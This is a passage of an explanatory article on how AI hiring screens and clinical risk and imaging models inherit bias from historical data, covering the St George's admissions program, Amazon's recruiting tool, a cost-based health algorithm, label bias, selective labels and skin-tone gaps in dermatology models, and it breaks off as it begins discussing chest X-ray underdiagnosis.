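# Bias inherited from historical data in AI hiring and health systems: older applicants and under-represented patients

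## How a model can learn past exclusion

AI systems help decide which job applicants get an interview and which patients get extra care. Most are predictive models, programs that learn their rules from records, which include people's past decisions. If recruiters at a firm used to pass over applicants in their fifties, or doctors ordered fewer tests for some patients than for others who were just as ill, a model that fits those records well will tend to do the same. This is called inherited or historical bias. It can affect any group that earlier decision-makers treated worse, including older workers, women and patients from racial and ethnic minorities.

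### An early case: St George's Hospital Medical School

The problem is older than modern machine learning. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, set out to automate the first reading of applications. That stage eliminated about three-quarters of applicants, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. Franglen wanted to save time and hoped a program would also remove inconsistencies between assessors. He studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, wrote rules to match, and kept adjusting them. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, British Medical Journal, 1988) reports that by 1979 the program's scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

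The national application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum, a non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score, and women lost three points on average. Two senior lecturers went to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. The commission published its findings on 25 February 1988, and four days later a minister confirmed in the British Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven (Hansard, 1988).

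As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview because of their sex or race. About 70% of interviewees got an offer, so these applicants could have missed out on roughly 40 offers a year, assuming they would have interviewed as well as the others.

Lowry and Macpherson wrote that the program had reproduced the selectors' prejudice without adding any. Its close match with the panel's decisions measured how faithfully it had copied that prejudice, though the school took the match as proof that the program worked. Many of the staff did not know what the program contained, and those who did failed to report the bias. However, the program left evidence. A line of code that deducts points for a name is hard to explain away, whereas assessors can deny that names influence them.

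St George's admitted more minority students than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, so the selectors whose decisions Franglen copied may have been less biased than those at other London schools. Nobody could check this, because no one knew how many minority applicants each school had rejected.

### What the systems do today

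A hiring screen is any step that narrows a pool of applicants before a person interviews them. Software can parse a résumé, which means sorting its text into fields for employers, dates, degrees and skills. It can then match those fields against a job description, score and rank the applicants, and reject everyone below a cut-off. Ranking alone can exclude people, because a recruiter who opens only the top 50 of 1,000 applications rejects the other 950 without reading them.

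Estimates of how common AI is in hiring depend a good deal on who runs the survey. SHRM, the American association for human-resources staff, polled its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 39% of respondents' organisations used AI somewhere in HR and 27% used it in recruiting, mostly for routine work such as parsing résumés and scheduling interviews. Firms that sell résumé services get much higher numbers. *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* (O'Bannon, 2026) is based on a MyPerfectResume poll of 1,000 American hiring managers. *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (Bramwell) reports a Resume Genius poll in which 79% used AI somewhere in hiring, but only 35% used it to screen or rank applications.

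The headline figures look high beside the US Census Bureau's business survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses that survey to estimate that about 18% of American businesses used AI for any purpose in April 2026. The gap is partly explained by firm size, since the Census figure counts a corner shop and a supermarket chain as one business each, and big firms are more likely to adopt AI. In SHRM's sample, 60% of organisations with at least 5,000 employees had AI in HR, against 33% of those with fewer than 100. A fair guess is that between a quarter and a third of employers use AI for screening itself. The share of applicants screened this way is probably higher, because large employers receive so many of the applications. In Britain, Onrec cites a 2024 survey by the personnel institute CIPD in which 31% of organisations used AI or machine learning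 in hiring, up from 16% in 2022.

The established tool in medicine is the risk score, an estimate of how likely a patient is to deteriorate, return to hospital or need extra help. ASTP (2025), the technology-policy office of the US health department, reported that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% in 2023, most often to predict how inpatients would fare. Among hospitals with such models in 2023, 92% used them for inpatient risk, 79% to identify outpatients who would need follow-up and 44% to recommend treatments, according to EMARKETER's *Most US hospitals aren’t testing their predictive AI models for bias*. Image readers, a second kind of clinical model, mark suspected disease on X-rays and scans.

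Chat-based tools are newer and have spread faster. They run on large language models, which learn to produce text from huge collections of it. They summarise records, draft notes and answer medical questions. In 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals had generative AI built into their electronic records, according to the survey reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 72% of American doctors used at least one AI tool in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. They used AI mostly for paperwork and research summaries, and 17% used it to assist diagnosis. Patients consult chatbots too, mostly without telling their doctors. Thirty per cent of the doctors believed that most of their patients used AI, and 8% said that most of their patients told them so.

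Ratnaparkhi, Moore and colleagues surveyed 941 academic physicians in 2023 for *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice* (2025), and 62% worried that AI would replicate human biases. Clinical errors were the only more common worry.

### What training does

Four variables describe the problem. X stands for the recorded features of a person, such as the contents of a résumé or a patient's test results and past visits. A is the protected attribute, a characteristic such as age, race or sex for which the law restricts discrimination. Y is the label, the outcome the model learns to predict, such as "was hired" or "cost of care next year". Y\* is the unrecorded quantity that the employer or doctor actually wants to know: how well the applicant would do the job, or how ill the patient is.

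Training is a search for a function f that brings f(X) as close as possible to Y, on average, over all the records. Y\* plays no part in the calculation. Suppose, then, that past assessors judged merit correctly except that they took d points off every member of one group. With A = 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else, the recorded label is Y = Y\* − dA. The function with the smallest average squared error is

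f(X) = E[Y\* | X] − d × P(A = 1 | X).

The model's score for each person is the merit expected from their features, minus the old penalty multiplied by the probability that someone with those features belongs to the group. If the penalty d is 15 points, an applicant whose surname and birthplace make membership 90% likely loses 13.5 points, and one whose form suggests a 10% chance loses 1.5, whether or not they belong to the group. If the features X carried no information about group membership A, everyone would lose the same amount and the penalty would not change the ranking.

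### Three routes from past exclusion to a model

The penalty d is a form of label bias, the error that arises when the gap between Y and Y\* is larger for one group than for another. Past hiring decisions are an obvious source, and Amazon's abandoned recruiting model is the standard example. Medical labels can look more objective than they are. Kulkarni and Visweswaran (2026), in *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, point out that a recorded diagnosis depends on the clinician's judgement and the available resources. Hospital admissions are a poor measure of illness among people who struggle to reach or pay for a hospital. A well-known algorithm that used the cost of care to measure need favoured white patients over black patients with a similar burden of disease.

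Exclusion also leaves gaps in the data. A group is under-represented when its share of the training or test data is smaller than its share of the people on whom the system is used. A firm that hired few people over 55 has few records from which a model could learn to recognise a good 60-year-old candidate. Training makes this worse because it minimises the average error, and a small group has little effect on the average. If a model errs on 10% of the majority and 30% of a group that makes up 5% of the data, its overall error is 11%. Reducing the smaller group's error to 10% would lower the overall error by only one percentage point.

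People who appear in the data may still be badly measured. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate oxygen in the blood, vary in accuracy with skin colour, so the model's input data is wrong more often for some patients than for others.

The remaining route is the proxy, a recorded feature that reveals a protected attribute. A graduation year reveals an applicant's age, and at St George's a surname served as a proxy for race. Kulkarni and Visweswaran note that models can detect race, sex and age from an electrocardiogram trace, so a proxy need not be something a person could read. In the formula, a proxy works through P(A = 1 | X) and does no harm there when d is zero. It becomes harmful when combined with a bad label, because the model can use it to identify whom to mark down. This is a reason to doubt repairs that address only one route.

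### Why an accurate model can still be unfair

Suppose 100 younger and 100 older people applied for a job, and 40 in each group could do it well. Recruiters invited all 40 of the capable younger applicants but only 20 of the capable older ones. A model then learns to reproduce those choices perfectly.

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Able to do the job (Y\* = 1) | 40 | 40 |
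| Recruiters invited (Y = 1) | 40 | 20 |
| Model selects | 40 | 20 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 20% |
| False negative rate, judged by Y | 0% | 0% |
| False negative rate, judged by Y\* | 0% | 50% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that a screen passes, here 40% for younger applicants and 20% for older ones. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate. For the older applicants, it is 0.5. The false negative rate is the share of people with the ability (or, in medicine, the condition) whom the system misses. Here it misses 20 of the 40 able older applicants, or 50%. Formal fairness criteria mostly specify which rates like these should be equal across groups.

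Developers normally test a model on records that they held back from training. Here those records come from the same recruiters, so the model's measured accuracy is 100%. Against Y\*, its accuracy is 90%, and all 20 errors are rejections of able older people. Breaking the results down by age does not reveal these errors, because the false negative rate measured against Y is zero for both groups. The program at St George's passed this same test in 1979, when it and the assessors graded the same applicants.

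Later performance data would not fully expose the error either. The firm can find out how its recruits performed, but not how the 20 rejected applicants would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are known only for the people an earlier decision-maker chose.

Where the labels are sound, testing by group reveals differences that the average hides. Kulkarni and Visweswaran cite a study of 56 programs for detecting irregular heartbeats, which found a 39% difference in accuracy between black and Asian subjects even though the programs' overall results were similar. In the 2023 data that EMARKETER summarised, 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked them for accuracy, but only 44% had checked them for bias.

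A correspondence audit uses an experiment to work around the missing Y\*. The researcher submits matched applications that differ only in a signal of race, sex or age. For example, two résumés might list the same skills and relevant experience, but one shows a degree from 1988 and the other a degree from 2014. Since the researcher has made the applications equally good, a consistent gap in invitations is evidence that the signal caused it. The method can test both human recruiters and software, though it may be impossible to tell from outside which of them rejected an application.

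American law classifies discrimination by how the exclusion comes about. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, as when a program deducts points from everyone over 55. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately excludes a protected group without adequate justification. For example, a ban on applicants with more than ten years' experience doesn't mention age but removes most people over 45. The plaintiffs in Mobley v. Workday, a lawsuit over hiring software, rely on disparate impact. British law in the 1980s drew a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination.

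### Written rules and real differences

Some biased systems did not learn their bias from past data. If a manager sets hiring software to reject everyone over 55, deleting that rule removes the bias. At St George's, the bias was partly written by hand and partly inherited. Franglen wrote the rules about names and birthplaces himself, but he assured an internal review that they came from data on earlier admissions and would make only a marginal difference. Such a mixture is harder to spot in a modern model, because the weights are set by fitting the model to data and there may be no line of code that mentions a name.

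A gap between groups can also reflect a real difference. Strokes are more common in old age, so a model is right to give 80-year-olds a higher stroke risk than 30-year-olds. In the notation, Y\* varies with A, and Y follows it. A difference in selection rates or average scores cannot by itself show whether the groups really differ or the label is biased. Real differences may also have unjust causes. Black, Indigenous, rural and poorer Americans have more hypertension, heart failure and stroke, which Kulkarni and Visweswaran attribute to inequities in society and in health care. A model that predicts those illnesses correctly has no label bias, and the hospital decides whether to respond with more care or less.

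Claims of a real difference between groups deserve checking, because they are also used to excuse discrimination. Lowry and Macpherson conceded that some overseas doctors did not speak English well enough to practise medicine, but said this could not excuse St George's, since the affected applicants had all applied through the national university form and would have had a good command of the language. A school that worries about applicants' English can test it, which is more reliable than judging it by their surnames.

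## When the training label records a past decision or a past cost

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, give a formula for label bias. With Y, Y\* and A as before, a label is biased if it matches Y\* more often in one group than in the other:

P(Y = Y\* | A = 1) ≠ P(Y = Y\* | A = 0).

Random mistakes that affect every group equally, such as typing errors, are not label bias. Whether a label is biased also depends on what the model is for. A patient's bill is a good label for forecasting a hospital's budget but may be a bad one for finding its sickest patients. So nobody can detect label bias from the data alone. Someone has to decide what Y\* is and find independent evidence about it.

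Suppose 100 younger and 100 older people apply to a firm, and 60 in each group could do the job. Recruiters hired 45 of the able younger applicants, 30 of the able older ones and nobody else. The label "hired" matches ability for 85 of the younger applicants (the 45 hires and the 40 who could not do the job) but for only 70 of the older ones, so the label is biased against older applicants.

The formula can miss a bias because it counts mismatches regardless of whom they favour. If the recruiters had rejected 15 able younger applicants and hired 15 older ones who could not do the job, the label would match ability for 85 people in each group. Counting each kind of error separately is safer. In the original example, the recruiters rejected 25% of the able younger applicants and 50% of the able older ones.

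### How a cut-off widens the gap

Suppose a model is trained to predict "hired" from these records, and the résumés show who is able and who is older but contain nothing else that separates the able people recruiters hired from the able people they turned away. The model's best prediction is then the rate at which recruiters hired each kind of applicant. Able younger applicants score 45/60 = 0.75, able older ones score 30/60 = 0.50, and everyone else scores zero. If the firm sets a cut-off of 0.6, all 60 able younger applicants pass and no older applicant does.

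| Rule | Younger selected | Older selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' past choices | 45 | 30 | 0.67 |
| Model, cut-off of 0.6 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Model, 75 highest scores | 60 | 15 | 0.25 |
| Model, cut-off of 0.4 | 60 | 60 | 1 |

The scores reproduce the old bias, and the cut-off exaggerates it by turning a difference in odds into a yes or a no. If the firm instead held a lottery and used each score as that person's chance of winning, it would select about 45 younger and 30 older applicants, as before. The recruiters were inconsistent, which gave an able older applicant an even chance. The model gives all 60 able older applicants the same score, so they pass or fail together. Real résumés vary more than these, so some older applicants would pass, but a high cut-off will usually widen the gap between two groups when one group's scores tend to be lower.

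Here too, a test on past records would not alert the firm to the problem. If "hired" is the correct answer, the cut-off of 0.6 makes 45 errors in 200, because it passes 15 younger people whom recruiters rejected and fails 30 older people whom they hired. The cut-off of 0.4, which passes every able applicant, also makes 45 errors, so both are 77.5% accurate on the records. When the test uses ability instead, the 0.6 cut-off is 70% accurate and the 0.4 cut-off is 100% accurate.

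More data would not help either, because ten times as many records would still show that recruiters hired half of the able older applicants. Li and colleagues tested methods that choose which new cases to label, including some designed for fairness, on simulated and real data. They found that when labels are biased, collecting more data could make the bias worse, and gaps in measured performance could make the wrong group appear disadvantaged. A correction such as reweighing, which counts some training records more heavily than others, can narrow the gap between the two scores, but the firm must first suspect that the label is biased.

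### Amazon's recruiting model

The best-known hiring case comes largely from one Reuters story. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. Amazon began the work in 2014 and set up a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, which scored applicants from one to five stars, and taught each model to recognise some 50,000 terms from past résumés. The training data were résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

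By 2015 the company had realised that its models treated men and women differently for software and other technical jobs. They marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

Amazon edited the programs to treat the offending terms neutrally, but it left the training data unchanged, along with tens of thousands of other terms, any of which could be a proxy for sex. Dastin's sources said there was no guarantee that the models would not find other ways to discriminate, though he does not report that anyone found the edited models doing so. Bias may not have been the only reason Amazon ended the project. The models often recommended unqualified people, with results close to random, and Amazon disbanded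 the team by the start of 2017 after executives lost hope in the project.

Dastin does not say exactly what label the models learned to predict, although people usually describe this as a case of biased hiring decisions. If the models predicted who was hired, a shortage of women among the applicants would not by itself lead them to mark women down. Had Amazon hired 10% of its male applicants and 10% of its female ones, the word "women's" would not have helped a model predict who got the job. Perhaps Amazon had hired a smaller share of the women who applied than of the men, which could mean label bias. Or perhaps the models rewarded resemblance to past applicants, in which case the small number of women was the problem. Dastin does not report which of these happened, how large the penalty was, or how many people it affected.

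It is also unclear how much the tool influenced hiring. The sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates" but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The case is good evidence that a model can pick up a preference nobody asked for, but it only weakly supports the claim that applicants lost jobs as a result.

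Developers still use past decisions as labels. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) describe a model that their employer, the hiring-software company Eightfold, trained on hiring data. They tested it on about 10,000 pairs of applicants and jobs from 2023 and 2024, and counted applicants as successful if, for example, they had been invited to an on-site interview, offered the job or hired. Given one successful and one unsuccessful applicant, the model ranked the successful one higher 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best general-purpose language model they tested. The Eightfold model's lowest impact ratio was 0.957 by race and 0.933 by sex.

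Those ratios are encouraging, but they come from the vendor and do not cover age. The 85% is harder to interpret because it measures how well the model predicts employers' choices, and the program at St George's also predicted human choices well. If the employers could see Eightfold's scores when they chose, some of the agreement would reflect the model's influence on them.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

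The evidence from medicine is much stronger, because researchers obtained a commercial algorithm's inputs and scores along with the patients' later health. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that selects patients for "high-risk care management" programs, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so American health systems use algorithms to choose who gets them. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year.

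The sample covered 6,079 black and 43,539 white insured primary-care patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program and referred those above the 55th to their primary-care doctors, who considered whether they would benefit.

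The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for black and white patients, but black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 among white patients. Laboratory results and blood-pressure readings also showed that black patients had worse hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

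Obermeyer and colleagues found that black patients generated, on average, $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Their costs were lower for inpatient surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. The researchers could not determine how much of this pattern came from poverty, transport, work and childcare, and how much from distrust of doctors or the way doctors treated black patients. Whatever the causes, even an accurate prediction of cost would understate how ill black patients were.

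To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing relatively healthy white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker black patients from below it, one at a time, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Among patients selected automatically, the black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure, the study's most quoted result, is not the share that would result from ranking all patients by illness, because the swaps never brought in a sick white patient from below the line. A real model also could not reach that share just by switching labels, because it has to predict next year's illness before it happens.

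### Changing the label

To see the effect of changing the label, the same researchers trained three models in the same way on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

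| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding ill ones. Even for a hospital that runs the program to save money, avoidable cost was a better label than total cost, because such programs save money mainly by preventing emergencies. The model trained on avoidable cost captured 21.5% of avoidable costs, against 18.7% for the one trained on total cost. Total cost may be popular because it is convenient. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major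 Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said that cost is available in many data sets and needs no cleaning.

The manufacturer, Optum, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, black patients in this group had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Optum and the researchers then changed the label to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and kept the rest of the method the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This result measures the quality of predictions on past records, not whether more black patients then received a nurse's help or whether their health improved.

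Optum accepted the researchers' numbers but, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, called their conclusion "misleading" because the cost model was only one of several things meant to guide selection, the most important being the doctor's expertise. In the study, however, doctors did little to correct the algorithm. Of the patients actually enrolled, 19.2% were black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

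New York's financial and health regulators wrote to the company after the study appeared. Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* quotes their demand that it show the product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company, welcomed the study's "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost". The model did predict cost well, which nobody had disputed.

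A hospital that has only cost data can sometimes predict patients' needs more accurately by leaving out a feature. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, questioned the usual advice to give a model every available feature. Let Z be an extra feature and X all the others. Suppose that, among people with the same X, a higher Z goes with a higher label Y, but Z is unrelated to the true outcome Y\* or goes with a lower one. They proved that leaving Z out then reduces the mean squared error in predicting Y\*, provided the full model is linear in Z. Past spending may be such a feature. Of two equally ill patients, the one who spent more last year will probably spend more next year, without necessarily needing more care.

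They tried this on a synthetic version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the real records to protect patients' privacy. Both of their models predicted cost. The full model used 150 features, and the smaller one used 128, leaving out past spending, age, sex and race. At every program size, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more black patients.

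The result also holds for the 200 job applicants. If the model cannot tell who is older, all 120 able applicants score 75/120 = 0.625 and pass the cut-off of 0.6. The model becomes better at predicting ability, although it becomes worse at predicting "hired". This works only if nothing else on the résumé reveals age.

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, reanalyzed the cost data with a method that estimates how much data a model needs to learn each group's records. If the estimates differ for patients with the same label, the label may mean different things in the two groups. With 1,024 patients, the estimates differed clearly between high-risk black and white patients when total cost defined risk, but not significantly when chronic conditions did. This suggests that a hospital could spot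 a bad label from a small sample. The data came from the same case as the original finding, however, so this is not an independent replication.

It is hard to tell how many health systems have changed their labels. In their *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues reported finding biased algorithms throughout the health-care system in work with dozens of organisations. In written testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024), Obermeyer said that many of the algorithms his team had studied were still in use, and that developers often sold predictions of cost as predictions of "health risk". He said the same error would affect poorer, rural and less-educated patients, who also get less care than they need. He knows the field well, but he gave no count of the systems involved, and he disclosed that he had co-founded a company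 that offers to evaluate such algorithms.

### People whose outcomes nobody recorded

Chronic conditions are a better label than cost, but recorded diagnoses also depend on access to care. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) examines a model that used age, race and body-mass index to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes. Its scores understated the risk of diabetes in every group, most of all among black, Asian and Hispanic patients. A clinic that relied on these scores would screen too few people, especially from those three groups.

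Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 people with diabetes. Doctors test a random 80% of the first group and a random 50% of the second, so the records contain 80 diagnoses in the first and 50 in the second. A model that treats untested patients as healthy will put the risk at 8% and 5%, when it is 10% in both. If the clinic then uses these scores to decide whom to test, the second group will get even fewer tests and look even healthier in next year's records.

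Leaving out the untested patients would give the right answer here, 80 in 800 and 50 in 500, but only if the doctors tested people at random. In practice, doctors test people who seem ill, so the tested patients are a poor guide to the rest.

This is a medical example of the selective labels problem. Much of the research on the problem concerns bail. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, nobody can observe whether a defendant held in jail would have missed a court date if released. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes this problem from the use of a stand-in such as cost. A hospital has a cost record for every patient, though cost is the wrong measure, while selective labels leave some people with no recorded outcome. Job-performance ratings can have both faults, since they contain supervisors' prejudices and exist only for people the firm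 hired.

If the firm with the 200 applicants replaces the label "hired" with "performed well in the job", the success rate among those hired is 100% in both age groups, because all 75 performed well. The firm has no performance records for the 55 younger and 70 older people it rejected, so as far as it knows, anywhere from none to all of them could have done the job. The share of able people could therefore be anything from 30% to 100% among the older applicants and from 45% to 100% among the younger ones. The records are consistent with the true figure of 60%, but also with the recruiters having judged everyone correctly and fewer of the older applicants being able.

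Without more evidence, the firm cannot tell how many able applicants its recruiters missed, or whether the gap between 45 and 30 hires was justified. It also cannot fully test a new model, because the most informative cases would be applicants the model selects but the recruiters rejected.

Information that was never recorded makes this worse. Suppose 100 applicants have equivalent résumés, and recruiters interview them all and hire 40, of whom 36 do well. A model trained on the hires will give every such résumé a score of 0.90. That score is about right if the recruiters learned nothing from the interviews, but it may be too high if the interviews were good at spotting talent, because most of the other 60 might have failed. The records are consistent with a true success rate for all 100 anywhere between 36% and 96%.

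*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows mathematically that if the decision-maker saw things that the data leave out, the records generally give only a range of possible answers to the question of whether an algorithm could improve on human decisions. A single answer requires two assumptions. The first is that, among people with the same recorded features, selection was unrelated to the outcome. The second is that people of every recorded type had some chance of being selected and some chance of being rejected. A firm that never hired anyone over 60 violates the second assumption, and it cannot fix this by giving more weight to similar past hires, because it has none.

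De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argued that standard corrections often fail even when the decision-makers had no information beyond what the data recorded. They proposed filling in some of the missing outcomes using cases on which experts consistently agree. This makes sense for a patient whom nearly every doctor would send home without a test. It is riskier in hiring, where recruiters may agree because they share a prejudice, which the method would then add to the data. The researchers also suggested using expert consistency to check whether a model trained on such data would be unreliable or discriminatory.

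A firm can see which of its hires did badly, and a hospital can see which of its tests found nothing, so their records can help them choose more carefully among the kinds of people they already select. The records are much less useful for identifying people who were wrongly left out. To find those people, an employer can hire some applicants whom the old rule would have rejected, as algorithms that seek out rarely hired groups are designed to do. Researchers can also look for an outcome that does not depend on the earlier decision, such as later heart attacks among untested patients or patients' own reports of knee pain.

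## Patients who are missing from medical data or measured badly

Correct labels do little to help patients who barely appear in the data or whose test results are wrong. More records can make up for a shortage of patients, but they don't correct measurement errors, because a faulty instrument will make the same error in the new records.

### Why a small group counts for little

An overall accuracy figure can hide poor results for a small group. For example, if a model is correct for 95% of the majority and 70% of a minority that makes up a tenth of the population, its overall accuracy is 92.5%.

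Training minimises the same kind of weighted average. Take a very simple model that uses one number, θ, for everyone, such as the thickness of a normal heart wall. The best value would be a for the majority and b for the minority, whose share of the records is p. The choice with the smallest average squared error is

θ = (1 − p)a + pb.

Suppose the best value is a for the majority and b for the minority, and the minority makes up a share p of the records. The average of a and b, weighted by each group's share of the records, misses the majority's best value by p × |a − b| and the minority's by (1 − p) × |a − b|. If the minority makes up 10% of the records, its error is nine times the majority's.

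If both groups have the same value (a = b), both errors are zero however few minority patients there are. Under-representation does harm when the groups differ in something the model must learn. A more flexible model can use a different value for each group if it can distinguish the groups from the records. The number of minority patients then matters more than their share, because an estimate based on 100 patients is about three times as uncertain as one based on 1,000.

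Small samples can also hide the harm from people who test for it. Suppose a model detects eight of the ten ill minority patients in a test set. Its sensitivity, the share of ill people it detects, seems to be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. A model with a true sensitivity of 44% would still detect eight or more of the ten about one time in 40. With 80 detections among 100 ill patients, the interval narrows to 71–87%. If a small test finds no significant gap between groups, that is therefore weak evidence that none exists, and a large gap in such a test may be due to chance.

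### Skin disease

The large public collections of skin images show mostly light skin. The images are mainly of cancers and of the moles and other growths that doctors need to tell apart from cancer. Researchers usually sort skin tones by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, the palest, to type VI, the darkest. The scale describes how skin reacts to sunlight, so it is only a rough guide to colour.

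In 2022 Daneshjou and colleagues tested AI models that diagnose skin disease on a more varied set of biopsy-confirmed images, and the models performed worse on darker skin and uncommon diseases, according to the review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026). A meta-analysis, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025), put the average drop on darker skin at 0.07 in AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one, so a drop of 0.07 means the model ranks seven more of every hundred such pairs in the wrong order.

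A shortage of images may not be the only reason that models perform worse on darker skin. Aggarwal (2021), in *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, trained one model on images of lighter skin and another on the same number of images of darker skin. Both models had to distinguish melanoma from basal cell carcinoma, a more common and less dangerous cancer. The model for lighter skin still had higher sensitivity and fewer false alarms, according to the review *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2025). Perhaps some lesions stand out less against dark skin. Each set held only 150 images, so the result is tentative.

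Patients with darker skin may also have different diseases from those in the training data. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate this effect from that of skin tone. They fitted a simple classifier to the features extracted by each of four image models, leaving the models' weights unchanged. A cancer model trained on two of the large public collections had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each category) of 0.62 on the kinds of growth it had learned, but 0.21 on a collection dominated by other conditions, such as rashes and infections. Guessing among that collection's seven categories would score 0.14. DermLIP, which had learned from a broader range of skin images, fell less, from 0.52 to 0.36.

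The researchers measured the effect of skin tone using Daneshjou's images, which cover similar diagnoses in each of three skin-tone groups. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.10 to 0.18, depending on the model. The cancer model did worst on the lightest skin, and DINOv3, a general image model, did worst on the darkest.

That is weak evidence about skin tone in either direction, because each group had only 55 to 77 test images. If a model were 70% accurate for all three groups, the best and worst groups would still typically differ by about ten percentage points by chance in a test this size. The drop on unfamiliar diseases is harder to dismiss. A clinic that mostly treats eczema, ringworm and scabies in dark-skinned patients needs a model trained on those diseases, and adding dark-skinned cancer patients to the training data would not meet that need.

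Newer models that combine images and text still perform unevenly across skin tones. In *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types*, Patel Housley, Samia and Motaparthi (2025) tested OpenAI's 2024 model on 324 biopsy-confirmed images. The model was significantly less accurate for melanoma on darker skin (types III to VI) than on lighter skin (types I and II). In *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025), dermatologists graded the answers of a specialised model, SkinGPT-4, on 300 cases. Its scores differed by 0.10 to 0.15 between the lightest and darkest skin.

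*Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) found that two other medical models did worst on type VI skin. On images of ten diseases, MedGemma 1.5 scored 28.1% for that skin type and LLaVA-Med scored 9.8%. Guessing would do about as well as LLaVA-Med, so its main problem may be that it is poor at the task. The test comes from the developers of SkinGPT-R1, a competing model, who say their model reversed the gap. All these models are weaker than the leading general models of late 2026, whose gaps may be different.

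### Missed disease on chest X-rays

In the best-known early study of underdiagnosis by chest X-ray models, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public American collections, separately and together, with 707,626 images from 129,819 patients in all. They counted how often a model labelled patients "no finding" when their records listed a disease.

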